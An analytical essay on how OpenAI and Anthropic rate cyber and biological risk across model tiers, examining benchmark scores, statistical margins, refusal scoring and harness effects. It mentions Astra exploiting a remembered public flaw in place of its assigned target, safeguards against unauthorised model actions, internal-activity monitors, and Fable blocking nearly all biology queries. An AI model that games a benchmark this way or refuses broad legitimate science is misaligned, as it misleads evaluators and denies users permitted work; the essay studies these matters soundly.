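Sol did much worse on tests of harder parts of an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists Sol's best scores as 79.1% on SEC‑Bench Pro and 30.3% on ExploitGym. The two tests use different flaws, so the 49-point gap is only a rough measure of the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. Still, it fits OpenAI's claim that the GPT‑5.6 models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI justified broad access by arguing that this would help defenders more than attackers, but it warned that the advantage might shrink.

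### Puzzles chosen by an older model's failures

Most of OpenAI's original puzzles had become too easy for its models, so it tested GPT‑5.6 on 63 that GPT‑5.3‑Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. Choosing puzzles this way makes the older model look worse than it is.

Suppose an older and a newer model each solve 140 of 200 puzzles, and both solve 110 of the same ones. The older model fails 60 puzzles, and the newer model solves 30 of them. If a developer keeps only the 60 puzzles that the older model failed, the older model scores 0% and the newer one scores 50%, although they tied on the full set.

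A score for GPT‑5.3‑Codex on the 63 puzzles would therefore be a poor measure of progress. GPT‑5.4 and GPT‑5.5 may also be at a disadvantage, since models from the same developer probably share some weaknesses. The order of Sol, Terra and Luna is more reliable because OpenAI didn't choose the puzzles based on these models' failures. Even so, removing the easy puzzles exaggerates the gaps between the tiers, and Luna would lose extra points if it resembled GPT‑5.3‑Codex more than Sol did.

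Selecting tasks that models failed can also fill a test with broken tasks, as OpenAI's audit of SWE‑bench Verified showed. Sol solved nearly all the puzzles here, so few of them seem to be broken.

The new set consists of puzzles that GPT‑5.3‑Codex rarely solved. OpenAI had already rated that model High, so another model could do badly on the set and still be High. A poor score would therefore not have justified dropping the stronger safeguards, though a good score is a reason to apply them.

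### Ruling out a family by testing its flagship

OpenAI used VulnLMP to argue that Sol was below Critical, then extended the conclusion to Terra and Luna without reporting VulnLMP runs for either. Sol had failed to produce a working exploit of critical severity in any of the tested projects "in standard configurations", and OpenAI reasoned that Terra and Luna would presumably fail too, because they were smaller and did worse on easier tests such as the puzzles.

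This is a sensible way to save effort, and it is fairly convincing for Luna, which scored well below Sol on the cyber tests and most of the AI research tests.

The case for Terra is weaker because two models can rank differently on different kinds of work. Terra outscored Sol on two of OpenAI's AI research tests, NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite. Those results may have been due to chance, but they came from long, open-ended tasks, which resemble VulnLMP more than the puzzles do. The puzzles also barely test the skill that held Sol back, which is choosing among hundreds of doubtful leads. That is a large part of real vulnerability research, but a puzzle usually has one intended solution, so a model could be worse at puzzles and still be better at choosing leads.

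Sol may also be more capable than its own failure suggests. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give a lower bound on capability, since better prompts, more time or additional training might bring out more. Terra being weaker than Sol shows that Terra is below Critical only if Sol's true ability is below Critical. OpenAI also doesn't say how many VulnLMP campaigns it ran, which affects how much can be concluded from Sol's failure. After ten independent failed attempts, Sol's true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). After 100, the limit would be about 3%.

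VulnLMP also covers only one of the two ways a model can qualify as Critical. It tests whether a model can develop zero-day exploits, not whether it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened organisation. The closest evidence on the second ability comes from simulated attacks run by outside evaluators, and OpenAI reports those results only for Sol.

Price is another reason to be careful, although it matters more for High than for Critical. A Luna token cost one-fifth as much as a Sol token, so an attacker could make about five attempts with Luna for the price of one with Sol. If each attempt is unlikely to succeed, Luna gives a better chance for the same money whenever its success rate is more than a fifth of Sol's. OpenAI's argument implies that Luna's success rate is zero for Critical-level exploits, in which case the lower price gives no advantage.

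The inference matters because OpenAI gave the three models different safeguards. Sol and Terra had a new system that monitored the model's internal activity and could interrupt a harmful answer as the model wrote it. Luna had other automated filters but not this one. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming product, also let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Both decisions rely on the less capable models being less dangerous.

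OpenAI could have checked much of this by running VulnLMP on Terra. Terra's tokens are half the price of Sol's, so this would probably have cost less than the runs OpenAI had already done.

### The first High rating for a fast model

OpenAI gave GPT‑5.5 Instant a High rating in both cybersecurity and biology on 5 May 2026. Two months later, it nevertheless said in the GPT‑5.6 card that GPT‑5.6 was the first family in which "smaller and faster" members received a High rating in any category.

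Instant is the model OpenAI offers in ChatGPT for quick answers. It isn't simply the main GPT‑5.5 model at a lower effort setting, because it did worse than that model (called GPT‑5.5 Thinking in that card) even when OpenAI tested it at extra-high effort. OpenAI gave Instant a High rating because it roughly matched GPT‑5.4 Thinking on the cyber tests.

May is a better date than July for when High capability first spread beyond the flagship, because Instant was a faster, less capable model of the same generation, sold alongside a stronger one. The July claim may still be literally true, since OpenAI has not said whether Instant has fewer parameters than the main model, and it may not count Instant as a family member like Terra and Luna.

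OpenAI rated Instant High even though it performed poorly on long tasks and much worse than GPT‑5.5 Thinking on the cyber range, which measures one of the three skills that OpenAI considers necessary for severe attacks. OpenAI seems to have followed precedent, since Instant matched a model it had already rated High. The ratings are based on performance at extra-high effort, while ordinary users get Instant at low effort.

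### Why OpenAI rated GPT‑6 Astra Critical

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for a coming model named Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical under its own framework, which other developers don't use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described this more broadly, as the first time that any model had posed such a risk.

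By then OpenAI had changed most of its tests. According to its card for Astra, it retired the capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE‑Bench because they were saturated. It replaced VulnLMP with automated tests and research supervised by experts.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest effort setting tested. OpenAI suspected contamination because the flaws were old and public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered and used a different published flaw in the same software. This skill would be useful to an attacker, but it isn't what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

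OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra fully exploited 31.5% of them on average. The drop from 100% may not be due only to contamination, because the scoring also changed. The original test gives partial credit and combines five attempts at each flaw, while the new figure is a rate of complete success. The new result is better evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score, but it is a rough estimate because, with only 20 flaws, the standard error is about 10 points.

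Two other new tests compared Astra with GPT‑5.6 Sol:

- SRE‑Bench tests reverse engineering on 262 compiled files, built from 19 programs that its developers wrote privately. With four attempts each, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol solved 68.7%. Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens.
- Sandbox Bench contains 22 targets modelled on software like that in OpenAI's own systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one.

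The most direct evidence came from trials on a browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code and some common research tools. Astra could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 subagents. Experts monitored the trials for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra produced a working browser exploit chain after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release. That took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

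These results come close to the Critical definition, but a strict reader could argue that they don't satisfy the word "many". OpenAI's trials covered two targets, and Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI's decision still seems right to me as a precaution, because a browser and an operating system are among the hardest and most important targets, and waiting for a long list of successes would be reckless.

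OpenAI reports no result for GPT‑5.6 Sol on those two targets under the same rules. The set-up, such as the 64 subagents, could therefore explain part of the difference between Sol's failure in July and Astra's success in September. It is unlikely to explain all of it, given Astra's large lead on Sandbox Bench.

The Critical rating required safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking unauthorised harmful actions. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened its protections, and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios reported that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

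### Cheaper tiers below a Critical flagship

OpenAI rated both GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna High when it added them on 22 September. To support the ratings, it compared the new Sol with the old one and found no clear improvement, and Luna did worse than Sol. OpenAI could not reuse its argument for GPT‑5.6 because this time the flagship was rated Critical.

| Test | GPT‑6 Astra | GPT‑6 Sol | GPT‑6 Luna |
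|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| ExploitBench with 20 recent flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC‑Bench Pro | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

Luna scored 43.4% on the original ExploitBench but completed no exploits on the recent flaws, which shows how much partial credit and familiar flaws can inflate a small model's score. GPT‑6 Sol's best scores on SEC‑Bench Pro and ExploitGym (22.1%) were lower than GPT‑5.6 Sol's, although the older model used more tokens to reach its best scores.

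The comparison makes a High rating plausible for GPT‑6 Sol, but that depends on whether OpenAI was right about GPT‑5.6 Sol in July. OpenAI based its decision about GPT‑6 Sol on automated tests and reports no long trial of the model against a browser or operating system. That kind of trial provided the most direct evidence about Astra.

If TecAdmin is right that GPT‑6.2 Sol is also Critical, OpenAI's everyday model reached that level 75 days after the launch of its flagship, GPT‑6 Astra. The High level had taken about three months to spread from GPT‑5.3‑Codex to GPT‑5.5 Instant.

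### How Anthropic and Google treat cyber risk

The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as an area that needed further investigation, but set no formal threshold at which a particular ability would require a fixed set of safeguards. In 2026 the company managed the risk largely through the split between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, higher than the 59% that Irregular measured for GPT‑6 Astra, but one score is not enough to place Mythos on OpenAI's scale.

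Under Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps people with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add substantially to the severe harm that Google expects. Google also sets an alert threshold below that level to give itself time to prepare. Deciding whether a model has reached the level requires an estimate of who would use it and how much they could already do without it, which a benchmark can't provide.

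The companies' shared benchmarks don't settle the matter either. Google reports 88.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon on SEC‑Bench Pro and 90.5% for the cyber version of Neon, both above the 85.4% that OpenAI reports for GPT‑6 Astra. OpenAI, however, used the May 2026 edition of the test and replaced part of the public grading method after finding that it marked some correct answers wrong. Chance could also produce a lead of three to five points on a test of this size. Astra's Critical rating rests mainly on complete exploits, which SEC‑Bench Pro doesn't require.

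## Developers' own tests of biological capability

Developers infer a model's biological risk from tests of skills needed to make a dangerous pathogen, mostly written questions and harmless design problems. They can test hacking directly by letting a model break into an isolated computer, but no developer could safely run the equivalent test in biology, which would be to have someone make a dangerous pathogen with the model's help.

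### What High and Critical mean in biology

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts biological and chemical threats in one category. A model is High if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI regards biological threats as potentially more severe than chemical ones and uses biology tests as the indicators for the whole category, so an unusual strength in chemistry could go unnoticed.

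The High threshold concerns people with little training, and OpenAI hypothesizes that their main obstacle is laboratory work. Much of what a working scientist knows is tacit, learned by practice and rarely written down. Scientists also use experience to troubleshoot, which means working out why an experiment failed. If a model can supply that kind of judgement, it removes an obstacle that published papers leave in place.

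OpenAI's defences also rely on this obstacle. The company expects a novice to need repeated help over many steps, tailored to each failure. It is therefore less worried about a single answer that gets past its filters than about a long series of them, and it hopes that frequent refusals and account bans would stall a project.

Troubleshooting questions are still an indirect measure of how much a model would help a novice. The person who writes the question has already noticed the problem and described it clearly, which a novice might not manage. The novice would then have to carry out the model's answer successfully. Laboratory trials with people test these abilities much more directly.

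### The four tests for High

| Test | Questions | Expert baseline | Best GPT‑5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |

OpenAI uses each expert baseline as the indicative threshold, so the family passed three tests out of four.

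The virology questions came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model has to select every true statement and no false ones. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely succeeds. On average, 36 virology experts scored only 22.1%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the launch candidate beat all earlier models on three of the nonprofit's four knowledge benchmarks.

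Each ProtocolQA question presents a commonly published laboratory protocol with a glaring error added and describes the bad result. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options from an existing dataset to make the test harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory experience provided the human baseline.

Each question in the tacit-knowledge test has four choices, so guessing would score 25%. OpenAI created the test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published it. Some answers are supposed to be known only to people who have tried the procedure, and others only to people with contacts in the field.

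TroubleshootingBench also uses unpublished material. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, changing several steps of any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, based on realistic mistakes. Twelve other experts answered the questions to provide a baseline.

Some of these thresholds are harder to meet than others. In three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert who outperforms 80% of the others. In the tacit-knowledge test, it is a consensus score, based on the most common expert response to each question. A consensus score is usually higher than the scores of the individual experts. For example, if five experts each independently have a 65% chance of answering correctly, a majority of them will be right about 76% of the time. A model could therefore score below 80% on this test and still outperform most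 individual experts.

The ProtocolQA result also depends heavily on the baseline. Sol's scores on the virology test, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are within 12 points of one another, but the thresholds range from 31% to 54%. ProtocolQA has the highest threshold, presumably because scientists find glaring errors in common protocols easier to fix. The thresholds are also uncertain. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile on TroubleshootingBench is close to the third-best person's score, so replacing one expert could have moved it by several points.

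### How much weight the passes can bear

Sol scored 24.5 points above the passing threshold on the virology test, well beyond the 95% margin of error, which is about 5 points with 350 questions.

The tacit-knowledge result is much weaker. With 60 questions, a score of 84.1% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the plausible range of 75% to 93% includes the 80% threshold. A model with a true score of exactly 80% would score this high by luck about one time in five. OpenAI also reports the best score from three models, which makes a lucky pass more likely. If all three had a true score of 80% and their luck was independent, the best would reach 84.1% about half the time. Their luck is not fully independent because they answer the same questions, so the real chance is between one in five and one in two.

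A score of 84.1% on 60 questions does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers, which suggests that OpenAI averaged several runs. Averaging runs does not make up for the small number of questions.

Refusals make the score harder to interpret. Models decline some of these questions or give deliberately incomplete answers, and OpenAI counts all such responses as correct to avoid underestimating what a model knows. A model that refused every question would therefore score 100%.

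The adjustment raised GPT‑5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%, so the model must have refused about 19% of the questions. It answered the other 81% and got about 80% of those right. If it would have answered the refused questions correctly at the same rate, its true score would be 80%, which is the threshold. If it could only have guessed at them, its true score would be about 70%.

An adjusted score is therefore best read as an upper limit. If that limit is below the threshold, the model probably lacks the ability, but a score above the threshold is poor evidence that the model has it.

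The refusal rule may also explain why Terra, the middle tier, beat Sol, the flagship, because a model that refuses more gains more from the rule. In OpenAI's separate refusal tests, Terra was slightly more cautious than Sol. It responded safely to 95.0% of the severe requests, compared with 94.3% for Sol, and wrongly refused 2.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.1%. These differences are small, and chance alone could explain Terra's lead on a set of 60 questions, so the result is no reason to think that Terra knows more practical biology than Sol.

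TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, but the three about each protocol are likely to get similar results, since a model that knows the technique will do well on all of them. If all the questions were independent, Sol's 48.0% would have a margin of error of about 8 points and would clearly pass. If each set of three counted as only one independent result, there would be 52 results, the margin would be almost 14 points, and the range would just include the threshold. The true margin is probably between these two figures, which still favours a pass.

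GPT‑5.6's best score was lower than GPT‑5.5's on both the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI suggests that the tests may be saturated and the differences due to noise. Saturation is plausible for the tacit-knowledge test, because expert consensus is only 80%, so a perfect score may depend on matching a debatable answer key. It is less plausible for TroubleshootingBench, where the best GPT‑5.6 model still got more than half the questions wrong. The lower score there may be due to noise or, more simply, GPT‑5.6 may have been no better than GPT‑5.5 at this kind of work.

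The failure on ProtocolQA is fairly clear by comparison. Sol would have needed about 12 more correct answers out of 108 to reach the threshold, which is just outside the margin of error.

### Why all three tiers are High

OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says that further laboratory studies with people could change it. The test results alone would not prove that a novice could do anything dangerous with GPT‑5.6, but they make it hard to argue that a novice couldn't, and OpenAI treats the inability to rule out a danger as a reason for safeguards. Failing to give a High rating when one is needed could contribute to mass deaths, which is far worse than the inconvenience an unnecessary rating causes some biologists.

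The virology test matters most for the smaller tiers because OpenAI reports that all three models passed its threshold. OpenAI had already rated GPT‑5.5 Instant High in biology, and its *GPT-5.6 August Update* gives the same rating to revised versions of Sol and Luna, which replaced Instant in ChatGPT.

A small model's low price is less of an advantage in biology than in hacking, because a biological project requires equipment, materials and months of work, which cost far more than a conversation with a model. Someone attempting such a project would want the best model available, and would use a small one mainly if its safeguards were easier to get past.

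That makes the safeguards on the small tiers important. All three GPT‑5.6 models have a two-stage filter, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a second model determines whether to block the answer. OpenAI reports that this system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a deliberately difficult test set. Sol and Terra also have a monitor of internal activity, which Luna lacks. The virology result suggests that Luna's practical knowledge might be close to theirs. If so, its lower tier is not enough to justify the difference in safeguards.

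### The three tests for Critical

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI assumes that designing a new pathogen is an important obstacle. It tests models on harmless biological design tasks that involve predicting or improving the behaviour of proteins and DNA. OpenAI recently replaced one test in this set, a test of biochemistry knowledge listed in the GPT‑5.5 card, with the capsid test used for GPT‑5.6.

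| Test | Threshold | GPT‑5.5 | GPT‑5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsid packaging (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| Protein binding (success within four attempts) | 30% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| DNA design (win rate against a free tool) | 90% | 13.8% | 13.7% |

The capsid test uses AAV, a virus that gene-therapy companies use to carry DNA into cells. Its capsid, or protein shell, has to assemble properly around its cargo. The model receives 5,000 capsid variants with laboratory measurements of how well each one packaged, then predicts the results for 1,000 others. It also has a computer on which to analyse the data. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order with the real one. Without ties, the formula is

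*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of variants and *d* is the difference between a variant's predicted rank and its true rank. A perfect order gives 1 and a random one gives about 0. If a model ranks four variants correctly except that it swaps the top two, Σ*d*² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Sol improved considerably on a simple method based on ESM‑2, a free protein model, which scores 0.288. With 1,000 variants, the standard error is roughly 0.02, so Sol is clearly below 0.600 and indistinguishable from GPT‑5.5. This is the closest Sol came to a Critical threshold. OpenAI based the threshold on expert advice and calls it preliminary, so it may not mark any real change in danger.

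In the protein-binding test, the model sees five similar designs for a protein meant to attach to a target. Standard software rates all five highly, but only one worked in laboratory tests, and the model is not told how many did. OpenAI reports that Sol solved 7.6% of the tasks, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

A score of 7.6% is worse than chance. Someone who picked one design at random would be right 20% of the time, and four independent guesses would include the right one 59% of the time. The score makes sense only if the models often fail because they name several designs or none. A later model could therefore pass the 30% threshold just by learning to name exactly one design, without knowing any more biochemistry. For the same reason, Sol's low score is weak evidence of how well it can judge proteins.

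The DNA test has 550 tasks. In each, the model starts with a random sequence of 3,000 DNA letters and changes it so that a particular protein that switches genes on or off should bind to it strongly. Other prediction programs score the result and compare it with a design by Ledidi, a free tool. OpenAI set the threshold at a 90% win rate because anyone can already use Ledidi, so a model that only matched it would add little. Sol won 13.7% of the time and GPT‑5.5 Pro won 16.5%. No model that OpenAI lists came close to 90%.

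A real user could run Ledidi alongside Sol, so Sol might still help someone use Ledidi well despite performing worse than it. Results from prediction programs can also differ from laboratory results, although this matters less when Sol performs so much worse than Ledidi.

Together, the capsid and DNA results support OpenAI's conclusion that Sol does not design biological molecules at an alarming level. They provide less evidence about the other way to meet the Critical definition, which is to run a project from design to finished product, because none of the three tests involves this. OpenAI also used red-teaming, in which specialists look for dangerous behaviour, and outside evaluations to reach its judgement.

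OpenAI published design results only for Sol but drew a conclusion about all three tiers, as it did with its cyber tests. The inference is safer here for the DNA test, because Terra would have to outperform Sol by a very large margin to reach the threshold. On the capsid test, the threshold is only 0.071 above Sol's score, so a direct test of Terra would have been worthwhile.

OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches the Critical level. With help from outside experts, it wrote four scenarios involving novel threats and developed six tasks to test its safeguards. In early trials, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts from people attempting those tasks.

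### GeneBench and scientific value

In its June preview, OpenAI presented better biology skills as a benefit. It reported that Sol outperformed GPT‑5.5 on GeneBench v1 while using fewer tokens. GeneBench tests long analyses in genomics and quantitative biology, where a researcher has to decide how to examine a large dataset.

A harder version, GeneBench-Pro, followed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, OpenAI controls how the data for every problem are generated, so it knows the right answer in advance and a program can grade the result. For example, the designers might create a dataset in which one genetic variant raises blood pressure by a fixed amount, then add a misleading difference between two hospitals. A careful analysis would recover that amount, while a careless one would attribute the difference between the hospitals to the variant. The program only compares numbers,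 so a long or confident explanation earns no credit.

Sol passed 28.7% of GeneBench‑Pro at its highest reasoning level, or 31.5% in Pro mode. The test uses constructed data, so every problem has a planned solution, whereas a real dataset may contain no answer. OpenAI designed the test and uses it to promote its own model. It has published ten of the questions and promised another 50 to Artificial Analysis for independent testing. This should help, although a score near 30% on 50 questions would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

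GeneBench tests data analysis and none of the hands-on troubleshooting behind the High rating, so OpenAI is not presenting exactly the same test result as both a benefit and a danger. The benefits and dangers overlap more in design. A model that predicts which capsids will package well would save a gene therapy company months of trial and error. OpenAI counts the same skill towards Critical because it could save someone trying to cause harm the same effort.

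Anthropic (2026) promotes a very similar skill in its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1. In a test called Library Ranking, a model sees laboratory results for one set of proteins and ranks new candidates from the same project. Mythos 5.1 scored 49.3% and the cheaper Sonnet 5 scored 41.3%. The gap was much wider when the models had to create new proteins, with Mythos 5.1 scoring 46.0% and Sonnet 5 scoring 20.2%. A small model may be nearly as useful as a flagship for choosing among existing designs but far less useful for creating new ones.

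Dangerous and legitimate biology require overlapping skills, so a developer cannot remove the danger without affecting legitimate science. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because capable attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. After an update in August, Fable passed about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model, which gives some idea of how many harmless questions the original filters had caught.

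OpenAI's models have also become less likely to refuse harmless biology requests. GPT‑5.4 handled 69.6% of these test requests without an unnecessary refusal, compared with 91.7% for GPT‑5.5 and 98.9% for Sol. The share of severe requests that the model itself handled safely fell from 95.8% for GPT‑5.5 to 94.3% for Sol. The filters add further protection, and vetted organisations can apply for Trusted Access for Biology Research, which permits some riskier work.

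### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic divides chemical and biological capability into CB‑1 and CB‑2. According to its card for Mythos 5.1, a CB‑1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB‑2 model could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's CB‑1 closely resembles OpenAI's High. CB‑2 and Critical both concern novel threats, but Critical depends on what an expert could achieve with the model, while CB‑2 depends on whether the model could stand in for the expert. A model that made experts much faster without replacing them could conceivably reach Critical and remain below CB‑2.

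In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as CB‑1 and judged that it was below CB‑2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. A state weapons programme already employs specialists, and a model could speed up their work considerably even if it could not do their jobs. A model below CB‑2 could therefore still be of considerable use to the most dangerous actors, which is why Anthropic restricts access to Mythos.

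Anthropic gives more weight to expert opinion and less to numerical thresholds than OpenAI does. Mythos 5.1 made modest gains over Mythos 5 on automated tests, but specialists who worked with it found that it had weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and a poor sense of its own technical limits. They found similar faults in Opus 5.5, which sometimes misrepresented scientific papers after relying on their abstracts. Users who were not experts in the subject could miss its errors. Because of these weaknesses, Anthropic kept both models below CB‑2.

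Expert testing can reveal faults that a multiple-choice test would miss, but the resulting judgement is harder for outsiders to check. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urges Anthropic to develop new CB‑2 tests with third parties, run more tests with people and commission independent risk assessments. It found no automated CB‑2 test newer than an RNA design task from May, although Anthropic had released several stronger models since then. The request for independent assessment is reasonable, especially since Anthropic describes these judgements as uncertain.

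### Whether Anthropic's smaller models have lighter safeguards

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 System Card* (2025) reports tests ranging from virology questions to trials of how much a model helped people plan. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help from Opus 4 and released it in May 2025 under ASL‑3, its stricter package of safeguards. Sonnet 4, the middle tier, had the lighter ASL‑2 package.

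By October 2025, Anthropic had extended ASL‑3 down a tier, to cover Sonnet 4.5 as well as Opus 4.1. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) assesses whether the company's small, fast model could help produce dangerous weapons. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, says that the model posed only limited risks of this kind, so Anthropic released it under ASL‑2.

Anthropic treats Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model it released in October 2026, as CB‑1. The middle tier reached this level of concern about four months after the flagship did, and the small tier reached it about 17 months after the flagship.

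The smaller models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, still have narrower safeguards than Opus 5.5 and Fable. They use Opus 5's filters, which aim to block help with known weapons. Anthropic rated Opus 5 as CB‑1 but not CB‑2. The safeguards on Opus 5.5 and Fable also limit research skills that have both good and harmful uses. Anthropic reasons that these skills matter mainly for novel weapons, where it judges Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to be well below Opus 5.5.

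Matching safeguards to ability in this way is sensible, but a model's overall rank does not determine how well it does on each task. Opus 5 scored 42.4% on the test of creating new proteins and Mythos 5 scored 40.4%, although only the public version of the model behind Mythos 5 had the broader restrictions. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on long research tasks.

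Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 because the model was not at the frontier. On four tests related to CB‑1, it scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5. Human experts had found serious weaknesses in the larger models that the automated scores did not reflect, so those scores alone may well have overstated Haiku's ability, which would err on the side of caution. However, a small model could have some practical strength that appears only when a person works with it for days, and Anthropic did not run the kind of test that would find it.

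## How the test set-up changes a score

When OpenAI launched GPT‑6 Astra in September 2026, the model had two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on ARC‑AGI‑3, a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The main difference between the two runs was the harness. Most score comparisons are harder to interpret because the model and the set-up change together. Comparisons where the model stays the same, or nearly the same, give a better idea of how much the set-up affects a score.

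### Harnesses

ARC‑AGI‑3 puts a model in an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. The model has to discover the rules and goal by trying things, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long.

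| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large, at 36 points, when both runs use maximum effort. Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness also beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and the run cost about $23,500 instead of $26,100. Effort made a large difference in one harness and almost none in the other, so whether more thinking helps can depend on the set-up.

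OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT‑5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about one-sixth as many output tokens.

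ARC Prize and OpenAI both have good reasons for their preferred harness. ARC Prize wants to compare different companies' models through the same minimal interface. It also argues that the Standard harness supplies everything needed to solve the games, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI points out that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature turned on, so a test without it measures a product few customers use.

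The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, although identical treatment can still handicap a model that learned to rely on retained reasoning. The adapter gives a better estimate of what a customer will get, and is more relevant to risk because a malicious customer can turn on the same settings. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

Scores from different harnesses should not be compared, but they often are. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, which TNW admits it also published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's came from a different one. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's lead falls from 92 points to 55. Sol also has a score of 38.3%, but it cannot be compared with Astra's scores because it comes from the public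 games and Astra's come from a different set.

A harness can also help one model and hurt another. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested GPT‑5.5 on 41 browser flaws in three set-ups. In a plain harness, the model reached the third of the test's five levels on 13 flaws. With coaching (automatic reminders when a model seemed stuck or stopped early), it reached that level on 22. In OpenAI's Codex software, it did so on 20, and the average cost per run fell from $51 to $10. The same coaching cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's total from 16 flaws to 8, and more of its runs ended early because of technical failures.

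These effects were much smaller than the largest gap between models. With the plain harness, Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on public sale, fully exploited 18 of the 41 flaws. No public model fully exploited more than one in any set-up.

The instructions at the start of a task can also change a score. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message, similar to one in Codex, with instructions to avoid needless files and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI says it did not tune the message for the test, but its footnote about the message applies only to Astra's scores.

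### Limits on turns, time and money

Every agentic test needs a stopping limit, and the kind of limit can favour a particular tier. A time limit favours a small, fast model, and a spending limit favours a cheap one. A limit on the number of turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool, favours a model that thinks at length before each action, which will often be the flagship.

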